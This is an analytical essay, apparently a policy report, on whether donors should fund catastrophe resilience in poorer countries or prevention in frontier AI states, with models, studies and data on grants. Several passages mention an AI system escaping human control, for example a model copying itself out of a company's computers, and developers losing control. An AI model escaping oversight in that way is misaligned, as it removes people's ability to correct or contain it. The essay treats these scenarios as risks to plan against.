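In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) doubts that pathogens give poorer countries much leverage. Companies can often get the same virus elsewhere, and it may be impractical to trace which sample or genetic sequence they used. He would impose the duty to share benefits when governments authorise a product for sale. He is probably right about the leverage, since Omicron was in many countries within weeks. But his alternative works best for governments with large markets. If Malawi refused to approve a vaccine, the manufacturer would lose few sales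 and Malawians would go without. Rich governments would have to impose the duty on their own manufacturers, and poorer countries are bargaining over viruses because they doubt that rich governments will do this.

### Lock-in

A country can lose practical control even if its government freely agrees to every step. Writers who doubt that most poor countries can adapt to AI by 2030 imagine a region where hackers rob the local digital bank until people go back to cash. A foreign company then offers a finished system with AI protection, and the region accepts. People's savings are safer, but local programmers never learn to build or defend such a system. The company, or a government with influence over it, can later demand money or political favours.

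The more it would cost a region to switch suppliers, the more its current supplier can demand. Suppose a rival system would cost $10 million a year, plus a one-time $30 million to switch. The rival would cost $80 million in total over a five-year contract, so the current supplier can charge up to $16 million a year before the region would save money by leaving. If the last local engineers who understood the records then emigrate and the one-time cost rises to $80 million, the supplier can charge up to $26 million a year.

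Health aid is an example of such leverage. In November 2025 Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* reported that the US government was seeking agreements with several African countries, under which the countries would share all their information on pathogens that could cause epidemics in exchange for aid against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. These governments could legally refuse, but several had little real power to do so, because patients who take HIV drugs every day can't wait while their government looks for another donor.

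Dependence may still be better than no defence. The banking region's own system had already failed. If hackers would steal $50 million a year from an unprotected digital bank, a protected one is worth having even at $26 million. Rich countries also depend on foreign suppliers, and few people think that German hospitals, for example, should write their own operating system.

The reply usually holds for a single purchase, but it leaves out the risk created when many countries buy from the same supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. If a hundred countries rely on one supplier for protection, it can fail all of them at once. That risk should worry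 a funder concerned with global catastrophes more than it worries any one country's finance ministry.

A funder can limit the damage by making it easy for the bank to leave its supplier. The contract could let the bank export its records in a format that other systems can read, and the supplier could train local engineers or work through a local company. But engineers who learn to run the bank's software aren't available to the hospital. Keeping cash in use is a less demanding precaution, and it lets people go on buying food during a dispute with the supplier.

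### Defences that serve repression

A government that controls its own defences may use them against its own people. Some writers predict that the first AI-assisted seizures of power will happen in countries that use advanced AI but don't produce it. They argue that companies design safeguards around the laws and politics of their home countries, so safeguards that block help with a coup in Washington might not block it elsewhere. Foreign powers that want minerals, markets or allies would also have a motive to back a local faction. These writers expect that once a method had worked where courts and the press are weak, others would copy it in richer countries.

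One of their precedents is the United Fruit Company, an American business whose large landholdings in Guatemala helped bring about the 1954 coup there. Another is the work of technicians from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in Uganda and Zambia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019, citing security officials, that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officers get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. The police then stopped his planned rallies and arrested him. The newspaper also reported that technicians in Zambia had helped the government get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who ran an opposition news site. Huawei denied the allegations, and the newspaper found no evidence that the company's executives in China knew of or approved the work.

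If the reporting is accurate, foreign technicians helped two governments spy on their critics. That is serious, but both governments were already in power, the reported methods did not depend on advanced AI, and Zambia's opposition won the next presidential election, in 2021. So the prediction that seizures of power will come first in developing countries is a guess. It is plausible because coups are more common there, but the most capable models, and the people best able to use them without supervision, are in the frontier states.

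Better evidence supports the more modest claim that tools of repression already reach poorer countries. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how governments in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America import surveillance systems, which officials can use to suppress dissent without answering to anyone locally. These systems are not based on large language models, so controls on the most advanced models would do little to stop the spread of surveillance systems.

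Some defences against catastrophe are also surveillance tools. A defence is likely to strengthen a government against its citizens if it can identify or track individuals and no independent body can stop officials from using it for other purposes. A phone system that traces the contacts of an infected person can also identify people who attended a protest. Singapore's government said its COVID-19 tracing data would be used only for tracing, then confirmed in January 2021 that the police could use it in criminal investigations. A team that scans internet traffic for malware could also read a journalist's messages. Medical oxygen and flood-tolerant rice don't carry this risk. Grain stores carry less risk than surveillance tools, though officials could refuse food to a district that votes for the opposition.

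A donor can often choose a version of a defence that is harder to abuse. Laboratories can detect a virus in a city's sewage without learning who has it. Where health workers need names, the health ministry can keep those names from the police and delete them after a few weeks. The donor could also insist that a foreign supplier be able to switch the system off if officials abuse it, but the country would then lose practical control of the system, which is the concern raised in work on lock-in. In a country where neither courts nor parliament can restrain the government, oxygen and grain are safer to fund than a national monitoring centre.

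### What poorer countries ask for

The leaders of the eleven BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia, met in New Delhi in September 2026 and issued a declaration describing AI as an "immense opportunity" for growth and development. In the passage quoted in The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all*, they called for cooperation to make AI more accessible while keeping it safe and reducing its risks. Xi Jinping, China's president, offered an open-source AI community and training courses. Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, supported both outside checks and government oversight for AI companies, and said countries should neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly.

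BRICS is an imperfect guide to what poorer countries want, because its members include rich Gulf states, most low-income countries don't belong to it, and China has its own models to promote. Still, the declaration's emphasis on access is a reason for funders to hesitate. A foundation that pays for cyber defence in a country whose government has asked for computing power is putting its own judgement ahead of that government's. The foundation's judgement may be better, but the project is more likely to last if local officials want it.

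Writers in poorer countries also ask for a say over the risks themselves. In *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, published in the Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on development in Africa, points out that most African countries use advanced models made elsewhere but may suffer more than their share of fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He wants their governments to press the UN for compulsory reporting of serious AI incidents, common safety tests, independent evaluators with real access to models, money for regulators, and a formal voice for countries without leading AI companies. He also wants tests of whether companies can suspend a system in an emergency.

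Some of these measures would be cheap, and even countries with weak institutions could benefit from better incident reports. But a formal say in decisions may not change much. Every state has an equal vote in the World Health Assembly, yet a year and a half after adopting the Pandemic Agreement, members still haven't agreed on its annex. A UN vote on AI would be even less effective if the states developing frontier AI ignored it.

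Gupta and Reddie criticise the current approach more sharply, arguing that it seeks security through scarcity, which for poorer countries means "enforced technological underdevelopment". Their main example is a rule the American government issued in January 2025, which would have given allies easy access to advanced chips, set quotas for many other countries and denied access to countries of concern. The government announced within four months that it would withdraw the rule, and in December it approved sales of powerful chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that such rules ration access by wealth and alliances instead of by evidence of danger, and that they do not cover small, specialised systems. The Ukrainian army, for instance, uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models and runs them on modest hardware.

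The complaint is convincing against quotas for whole countries, especially when a government sells exceptions. But a quota would probably have mattered more to India or Brazil than to Malawi, which lacks the electricity and money for a large computing centre. The complaint is weak against narrow restrictions, because no country's development depends on wide access to a model that can design pathogens.

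The main objection to wider access is that more holders of advanced AI mean more sources of danger. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder independently carries a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the combined yearly risk is about 3 per cent with three holders and about 18 per cent with twenty. The holders need not be malicious. Some opponents of wider access worry mainly that a developer will lose control of its own system, which could also happen to a well-meaning government.

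One could reply that keeping states out also creates danger, because they may race to catch up or build other weapons to compensate. In the formula, exclusion lowers n but could raise p. If competition raised p to 7 per cent for each of three holders, the yearly risk would be about 20 per cent, slightly more than with twenty holders at 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers. The reply applies mainly to large states such as India, since the poorest countries couldn't join the race.

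The objection is strong against spreading the means to train the most dangerous models, or unrestricted copies of them. It is weak against letting a Kenyan clinic use a model on a company's servers, where the company can still monitor its use, and it doesn't apply to giving Kenya a vote on how companies report incidents.

Countries that agree not to hold the most dangerous AI systems could reasonably ask for something in return. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Many of these states say the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. Poorer countries negotiating over AI would therefore be wise to ask for benefits they can collect at once, such as help to secure their hospitals.

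## The case for concentrating effort in frontier states

A donor who pays to secure a hospital in Malawi can't spend the same money on safety research in California. Many people who worry about global catastrophes would choose California, and they have four main arguments. Two of them, about where a danger originates and about extinction, support spending in the frontier states themselves. The argument about recovery supports spending on remote islands, and the argument about long-run influence supports spending in rich countries in general.

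### Stopping a danger where it begins

1. A few companies and governments decide whether some dangers arise at all.
2. If they prevent such a danger, they protect everyone, including people in countries with no defences.
3. Most resilience protects only the countries that build it.
4. So money should go first to influencing those companies and governments.

This argument favours spending at the source of a risk, which is in the frontier states mainly in the case of AI. If a company decides not to train a model that can design pathogens, people in Malawi are safer even if no engineers are trained there. But a donor who wants to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan should probably spend money in South Asia, and a virus can jump from an animal to a farmer almost anywhere. Even for AI, the argument gets weaker once the adaptation buffer has run out.

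Prevention also has to work every time, unlike a best-shot good such as asteroid deflection. Suppose that over a decade a few companies make 50 decisions to deploy a model that could do catastrophic harm, and each decision has a 99 per cent chance of being safe. The chance that all 50 are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

Mengesha makes the best objection along these lines, while granting that prevention still matters most for existential risk. Even if prevention has deserved most of the effort so far, additional effort may do more elsewhere. The safety policies of AI companies set out tests and the thresholds at which a company must add safeguards or hold a model back. They include little about what companies, regulators and power grid operators would do together after a failure. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. For example, nobody has agreed who would take charge if a model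 copied itself out of a company's computers but failed to make itself more capable, or how serious that event would be. The people involved might discuss such questions for the first time during the crisis.

Older fields have ways to avoid this. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear accidents, so officials in different countries know at once how bad an event is. Mengesha proposes something similar for AI, a registry of emergency plans. A public authority would list possible emergencies, and each company, cloud provider, infrastructure operator and government agency would file its plan in advance. Each plan would name its trigger, the action to take and the resources set aside. The authority would look for gaps, such as two organisations each waiting for the other to act first, and drills would test the plans. Some organisations might post a bond that they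 would lose if they failed to act.

Nobody has tried such a registry, and Mengesha admits that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out. The general point is still sound and fits the case for defence in depth, but poorer countries would gain little from it. Most organisations that would file plans are in the frontier states or other rich countries, and Mengesha considers worldwide coordination unrealistic for now and would rather start with single countries or pairs such as the United States and Britain. So the objection is mainly a reason to move money from prevention to response within those countries. Letting the cyber emergency teams of Kenya or Brazil read the scenarios and join the drills would cost little and might be a good use of a small grant.

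### If an AI system escapes control

The argument from extinction concerns an AI system that escapes human control:

1. An AI system far more capable than people might escape human control.
2. No country's own defences would stop such a system.
3. So prevention is the only protection, for Malawians and Americans alike.
4. The people best able to prevent it are in the frontier states.
5. So money to reduce this risk should go there.

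Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept all of this or something close to it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades. They expect companies to build systems that surpass people in every activity that matters strategically, and they think the default result is that people lose control and probably die out. They compare four ways in which governments might respond:

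| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI development together, then use them | Low | Low | Low |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High |
| Governments regulate lightly, much as now | High | High | Medium |
| Rival states slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High |

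The ratings are the judgement of two people who favour a halt and who also rate it as difficult to achieve. But they do show how little local resilience would matter on this view. The risk of losing control depends on what the developers and their governments do, so better hospitals in Malawi would not change any of the ratings.

Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic about the defensive technologies that Buterin wants to speed up, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. This is a claim about people who misuse AI, so it doesn't show that defences would fail against an AI system acting on its own. The second premise needs separate support, which comes mainly from the assumption that the system would be better than people at strategy, hacking and deception. If that assumption is true, the premise is hard to deny. But people might be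 able to contain a system that was only slightly better than them at those things, and then it would matter whether a country could run its power grid by hand.

Even if a biological attack is easier to launch than to stop, as they claim, masks, oxygen and early warning could still save millions of people from it.

A halt might require spending in poorer countries. Barnett and Scher list how international it would need to be as an open question. If developers could move their chips to a country that had not joined, someone would have to help that country's officials find and inspect large computing centres. Neither side of the debate says much about this kind of prevention in poorer countries.

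The best objection to the argument from extinction is that most catastrophes would leave survivors, whose number depends partly on resilience. Shulman and Thornley collect some estimates in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at only 0.1 per cent. In a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, the median estimated chance of an engineered pandemic killing at least a billion people by 2100 was 10 per cent, and of one causing extinction, 2 per cent.

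These are informed guesses, and AI may be an exception, as Open Philanthropy argues. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent, and Shulman and Thornley use the same figure for the risk of any AI disaster that kills most people. By Ord's estimates, AI accounts for about three-quarters of the combined existential risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Donors who accept his estimates and care above all about extinction have a strong reason to concentrate on the frontier states. That reason is weaker for donors who judge risks by the number of deaths. Barnett and Scher themselves expect that AI could also lead to engineered diseases, great-power wars and lasting tyranny, all of which people could survive.

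### Places from which civilisation could recover

Some people accept that resilience matters but would build it in only a few places:

1. After a global catastrophe, what matters most is whether civilisation recovers.
2. It could recover from a few places that kept their industry and institutions.
3. The places most likely to keep them are rich and remote.
4. So money for resilience should go to those places.

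Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, compared 20 island states that have more than 250,000 people and no land border in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), using measures in nine areas relevant to resilience. Australia came first, New Zealand a close second and Iceland third, with the others "all well behind" (quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *Aotearoa's ark*). A later ranking of 20 islands used 14 factors, including education, military strength and exposure to climate change. According to Newswise, the same three countries led, followed by Japan and Cuba. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Boyd and Wilson argue that islands' relative success during COVID-19 supports the case for island refuges, but they also discuss weaknesses that remain in even the best ones.

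An island that protects people from disease may not protect them from famine, so Boyd and Wilson (2022) tested food supply separately in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*. They took the food that each of 38 island states normally produces and subtracted the losses that climate and crop models predict after nuclear wars of different sizes. Five states could still produce at least 2,200 calories per person per day, the study's threshold, after the largest war, which puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. The figures below come from a summary they published before peer review, which changed some numbers but not the main conclusions.

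| | Calories per person per day after the war | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 2,939 | 231,000 |

Boyd and Wilson then compared islands on 13 factors that might help a society keep its technology, including energy, manufacturing, access to trade, social cohesion and defence spending. Australia again came out best, but it might be a target because of its alliance with the United States. They studied New Zealand more closely and found it much less secure than its rank suggests. The country imports all its refined fuel, has closed its only refinery and moves almost all its food by road. When they wrote, 1.2 per cent of its vehicles were electric. It also needs foreign parts, and often foreign engineers, to repair essential machinery.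 Boyd and Wilson think New Zealand could fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming if trade stopped for long.

The results therefore support the recovery argument less than people who cite them may assume. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, both poorer countries, passed the food test, but they have little manufacturing, so they would be better at keeping people alive than at rebuilding an industrial economy. *No Place to Hide?* reports that the equatorial Andes, including La Paz in Bolivia and Pasto in Colombia, would be good places to store food for a sunless period. It also cites research suggesting that India and sub-Saharan Africa got through the Toba volcanic eruption about 74,000 years ago reasonably well. A donor who cared only about recovery might fund a food store in Bolivia before any project in Germany.

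The larger problem with the argument is that its first premise judges success by whether civilisation survives, however many people die. The five islands have about 34 million inhabitants, less than half a per cent of humanity. Even if they took in everyone they could feed, the total would be about 1.5 per cent. A plan that saved those people and let billions of others starve would meet the premise's standard. Few people outside the study of existential risk would call that a success, and anyone who counts each life equally has no reason to.

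The plan might also fail by its own standard. *No Place to Hide?* warns that even Australia could struggle without imported medicine, fuel and fertiliser. If Brazil or Argentina survived, they could trade with Australia, and a country with several trading partners is more likely to keep its factories running than an isolated one. Protecting large populations in the Southern Hemisphere may therefore improve the odds of recovery as well as save lives. New Zealand can afford to prepare its own fuel supply, so a foundation would do better to press its government to do so than to pay for the fuel.

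### The long-run influence of a life

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead considered how saving a life affects people far in the future. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. What matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future.
2. Saving a life has ripple effects, because the person goes on to work, invent things and influence others.
3. These effects may be much larger in rich countries, where people innovate more and workers produce more.
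4. So, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country.

Beckstead wrote only that this conclusion seemed more plausible to him than its opposite, and he acknowledged that the two lives are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards. The phrase "other things being equal" is also important because it sets aside the cost of saving each person.

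In practice, saving a life costs far more in the United States than in poor countries. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation values each life that a safety measure is expected to save at $11.8 million. Charity evaluators estimate that the best health charities in poor countries save a life for roughly $5,000. Even if a donor could save American lives for a tenth of the department's figure, saving one would need to have more than 200 times the long-run effect of saving a life in a poor country to be the better use of money. Nobody has given a good reason to think the difference is that large.

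Critics objected to the conclusion as well as the arithmetic. Some said it reinforces racial inequality, since it would direct help towards populations that are richer and mostly whiter. Others pointed out that powerful people have long used similar reasoning to justify neglecting the poor. They often mention a 1991 memo signed by Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, which argued that moving polluting industries to poor countries made economic sense. Productivity also depends on history, so if a country is poor partly because others once colonised it, protecting the most productive people first would further disadvantage those whom colonisation had already harmed.

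Defenders replied that Beckstead was making an abstract comparison, not recommending that anyone give money to the rich. They added that people who care about the far future mostly want to prevent extinction, which would help everyone. This is a fair account of what he wrote, but it doesn't answer the charge of unfairness, because a government that took his conclusion seriously could still use it to decide who gets a vaccine first.

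The evidence is the weaker part of the argument, and critics said that a conclusion this troubling needs strong support from data or history. Beckstead offered a plausible mechanism, but we can't tell from it how large the effects are or how long they last. One of his readers noted that in the twelfth century the same reasoning would have favoured people in what is now Turkey over people in war-torn Britain, and anyone who followed it would have misjudged where the Industrial Revolution would begin. Faster innovation in the richest countries could also make the far future worse if those countries are inventing the most dangerous technologies, and the ripple effects would then count against saving the innovators there.

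In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two forms of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh most heavily in our decisions. In the expansive form, effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every choice, while in the minimal form they do so in far fewer. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard arguments establish only the minimal form, and they reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. Beckstead's comparison seems to need something like the expansive form, since it assumes that saving an ordinary life in Ohio or Lusaka has predictable effects on the far future. Someone who holds the minimal form can put great weight on preventing extinction and still treat those two lives as equal.

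A donor who accepts Beckstead's reasoning still has no special reason to fund AI safety in California, because the argument applies just as well to a cancer ward in Zurich.

### What Americans' own safety would justify

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without relying on the far future. They argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes because its citizens would pay to be safer. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than usual.

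The calculation starts with Ord's figures for the next century: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one over the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

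They then cost a package of measures for the decade. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, a network that looks for new pathogens in American waterways and sewage, diplomacy and treaties on nuclear weapons, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans the value is:

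0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000 lives

At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounted for ten years at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate government analysts use, the figure falls to $646 billion, which is still more than the package costs. The benefits are over 20 times the costs using the department's main value for a life, a 3 per cent discount rate and a cut in risk of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic.

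The weak step is the estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 points. It rests on a judgement that, across many worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That seems plausible, but it is a guess, and the package would fail the strictest version of the test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. The case for the pandemic measures is more secure. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A programme that reduced the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost.

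The package is also quite different from what the source argument recommends. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3 per cent of their itemised costs, and nearly all the rest is for biological threats. Much of that would pay for equipment, vaccines and early detection, which limit the damage after an outbreak has begun. A reader can therefore agree that the United States should spend far more without agreeing that prevention should come before resilience.

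Shulman and Thornley advise against governments going much further, as people who care mainly about the far future might want. A policy that put future generations above everything else could require deep cuts to pensions and medical care, and voters would reject it. It would also gain little, they argue, because the measures that most reduce existential risk already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test. Refuges are one exception, because they would save few people alive today. If longtermists persuaded Americans to contribute $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

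### Lobbying at home or spending abroad

If self-interest gives the US government enough reason to protect Americans, private donors may seem free to work elsewhere. They could leave vaccines and sewage monitoring in the US to the government and pay for what no rich government has a selfish reason to fund.

But a government that should pay often doesn't. Shulman and Thornley see a collective action problem, since almost everyone would gain from a safer country but almost nobody gains enough to campaign for one. Politicians also get little credit for disasters that don't happen. After COVID-19, for example, Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention from a large spending bill. Shulman and Thornley conclude that people willing to act for others should do the campaigning. If a $10 million campaign raised the chance of the full $400 billion package by one in 1,000, it would add $400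 million to expected spending, 40 times its cost.

That is a good reason to lobby, but it applies to some donors much more than others. American private foundations are taxed on money they spend lobbying for particular laws, although they can fund research and public education. A foundation in Oslo or Nairobi has few contacts in Congress. The failure after COVID-19 also suggests that campaigns can fail for reasons other than a lack of money, because by then every member of Congress knew what a pandemic could do.

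Who benefits depends on what the campaign achieves. People in Malawi would gain as much as Americans from safer AI models or fewer nuclear weapons on alert, but much less from a network that monitors American sewage. Shulman and Thornley mention a worldwide network, for which the United States might have to pay other countries large fees, but only as an example of what a government would do if it put the far future above nearly everything else. A donor who lobbies in Washington could still ask for some monitoring stations abroad, arguing that early warning from other countries protects Americans too.

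The same method gives a poorer country's government a weaker reason to act, even though its citizens may face an equal danger. Cost-benefit analysis values safety by what people are willing to pay for it, and poor people have less to pay with. If a government values a life at $200,000 instead of $7 million, the same cut in risk is worth one thirty-fifth as much per citizen, and many measures that pass in the United States fail there. The lower value reflects income rather than a decision that those citizens matter less, but it means that neither their own government nor the American one has enough reason to fund those measures there.

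So the answer depends on the donor. An American with political contacts should probably lobby the US government before paying for anything it could be persuaded to buy, and should ask for measures that protect other countries too. The foundation in Oslo has better reason to look for projects in the gap, such as oxygen for Congolese hospitals.

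## Comparing what an extra dollar does in each place

Filling a gap that no government will fill may not be the best use of a donor's money. The foundation in Oslo could buy oxygen for Congolese hospitals or pay for research in California that makes a catastrophe less likely to start. To choose, it has to compare what the same sum would achieve in each place. Much of this can't be measured, but a small model shows what the answer depends on.

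### Counting deaths alone

Suppose a catastrophe has a chance p of happening in the next decade and would kill D people, a share h of them in poorer countries. A donor has a fixed sum. Spent on prevention, it would cut the chance of the catastrophe by a fraction r. Spent on resilience in poorer countries, it would cut deaths there by a fraction s. The expected number of lives saved is then:

prevention: r · p · D

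resilience: s · h · p · D

Resilience saves more lives than prevention if s · h, the share of all expected deaths that resilience averts, is greater than r, the share that prevention averts. With invented values of h = 0.7, s = 0.01 and r = 0.005, resilience averts 0.7% of all expected deaths and prevention averts 0.5%.

The chance of the catastrophe cancels because it affects both results equally. If a pandemic became twice as likely, prevention would avert twice as many expected deaths, and the oxygen would be twice as likely to be needed. But people often estimate the effect of prevention in percentage points, and then the chance matters again. A project that lowers the chance by 0.01 percentage points has an r of 0.01 if the chance was 1 per cent, but only 0.001 if it was 10 per cent. The chance also matters to a donor comparing either option with malaria nets, which save lives whether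 or not a catastrophe happens.

Hardly anyone publishes a value for r, but Shulman and Thornley's proposal for the United States implies one. It would cut a risk of 1.85 per cent by 0.1 percentage points, which makes r about 5.4 per cent for the whole $400 billion package, or 0.0135 per cent for each billion dollars. Since their catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, a billion dollars spent on resilience would have to save about 675,000 people in that catastrophe to match the package, or one for every $1,500. With their more optimistic cut of 0.5 points, it would have to save one for every $300. Oxygen and masks might meet the $1,500 standard in a pandemic, though perhaps not in one so bad that hospitals had stopped working. The comparison is also rough because much of the package pays for vaccines and equipment, and because these figures are averages, while the first billion would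 probably do more than the last.

### Adding the long run

Some donors also care about what a catastrophe would do to later generations. Let k be the expected long-run loss from the catastrophe divided by its immediate loss. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that civilisation never recovers, and a donor thinks that outcome is 1,000 times as bad as the immediate deaths, k is 1. The value of k depends on the donor's values at least as much as on evidence. A donor who cares only about people alive today would set it at zero, while one who counts every possible future life might set it in the thousands.

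Let t be the fraction by which resilience lowers the chance that the damage becomes permanent. Preventing the catastrophe avoids the immediate and the long-run loss together, whereas resilience can reduce one without the other. As a share of the expected immediate loss, the benefits are:

prevention: r(1 + k)

resilience: sh + tk

With the same invented values as before, the results are:

| Long-run loss (k) | Effect of resilience on recovery (t) | Prevention | Resilience |
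|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

If resilience does nothing for recovery, the balance tips towards prevention once k passes 0.4. If it also makes permanent damage half a per cent less likely, resilience wins again. Subtracting one benefit from the other shows why:

resilience − prevention = (sh − r) + (t − r)k

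When k is very large, the second term outweighs the first. A donor who cares almost entirely about the far future therefore needs to know whether t is greater than r, and can almost ignore how many lives resilience would save immediately.

For oxygen in a Congolese hospital, t is probably close to zero. It might be higher for a plan that kept Argentina growing and exporting food, because survivors elsewhere would have a trading partner. If an AI system far more capable than people escaped control, s and t would both be close to zero, so any prevention that worked at all would be a better use of the dollar.

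### What the model leaves out

Some resilience projects, such as early detection of outbreaks, also make a global catastrophe less likely. If a project lowers that chance by a fraction u, its benefit rises by about u(1 + k), because it also spares rich countries and avoids the long-run loss. When k is 1 and t is 0, the benefit was 0.010 for prevention and 0.007 for resilience. A u of only 0.002 adds 0.004 to resilience, which brings it to 0.011 and puts it ahead. The model therefore undervalues disease surveillance, though not grain stores in a country that exports nothing.

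It also leaves out the benefits of resilience in ordinary years. Oxygen, for example, treats pneumonia whether or not a catastrophe happens. These benefits do not depend on p, so p no longer cancels. To use invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a decade, which makes 100,000 expected deaths. With k at 1 and t at 0, prevention saves 1,000 lives in expectation and resilience saves 700. If the oxygen also saves 400 pneumonia patients over the decade, resilience saves more, by 1,100 to 1,000. But if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, prevention saves more, by 10,000 to 7,400. The less likely the catastrophe, the more the choice depends on what a project does in ordinary years, and a donor who thinks catastrophes very unlikely may end up funding something close to ordinary health aid.

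Returns also fall as spending rises. Suppose the first million dollars does 7 units of good in poorer countries and 5 in a frontier state, and each further million in the same place does 10 per cent less good than the one before. A donor with up to four million should spend it all in poorer countries. A donor with ten million should spend seven million there and three million in the frontier state.

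It is easier to estimate s than r. A donor can learn something about s by timing a drill or watching how a district copes with a small flood. Nobody can observe r, because there is no way to tell what prevented a catastrophe that didn't happen. Some work meant as prevention may even raise the risk, for example if research on making AI models safer also makes them more capable. These are reasons to trust estimates of r less, but not to assume that r is small. For example, a donor who funded only measurable work would not have supported the negotiations to limit nuclear weapons.

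### Where the money goes

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the largest new source of money for this kind of work. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made it the largest US charity by estimated assets, though it began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year.

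The foundation has pledged $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience" together. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that it had not said how quickly it would spend this. A year later, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. Some of those grants belong to other programmes, so the foundation had approved at most 4 per cent of the pledge.

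Only part of this money is for resilience. The OpenAI co-founder Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI*, a post from the first half of 2026, that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety is prevention in the sense used here, and research on how children use chatbots is mostly neither prevention nor resilience. Much of the rest of the foundation's giving is for medicine. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced in *Public Data for Health* more than $125 million for scientific datasets, some of which could help against a pandemic.

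Nearly all of the roughly $41 million that the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025 stayed in the United States. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million for 208 American community organisations. In October 2026 it gave another $50 million to 163 American non-profits, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). These grants had little to do with catastrophes.

It is harder to say where the AI resilience money will go, because Zaremba does not divide it by country. He wants the cybersecurity grants to help organisations that can't afford good defences, a group that includes hospitals in both Malawi and Mississippi. One biosecurity grant gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, an American non-profit, to expand its system for spotting new pathogens before they spread widely. The OpenAI Foundation has also announced work on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, most of whom live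 in poorer countries.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a programme for "systemic AI safety", which is close to adaptation. Its first round had about £4 million for seed grants of up to £200,000 each. The lead organisation had to be British but could have partners abroad. The institute has raised far more for its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts that project's total at more than £27 million, including OpenAI's contribution.

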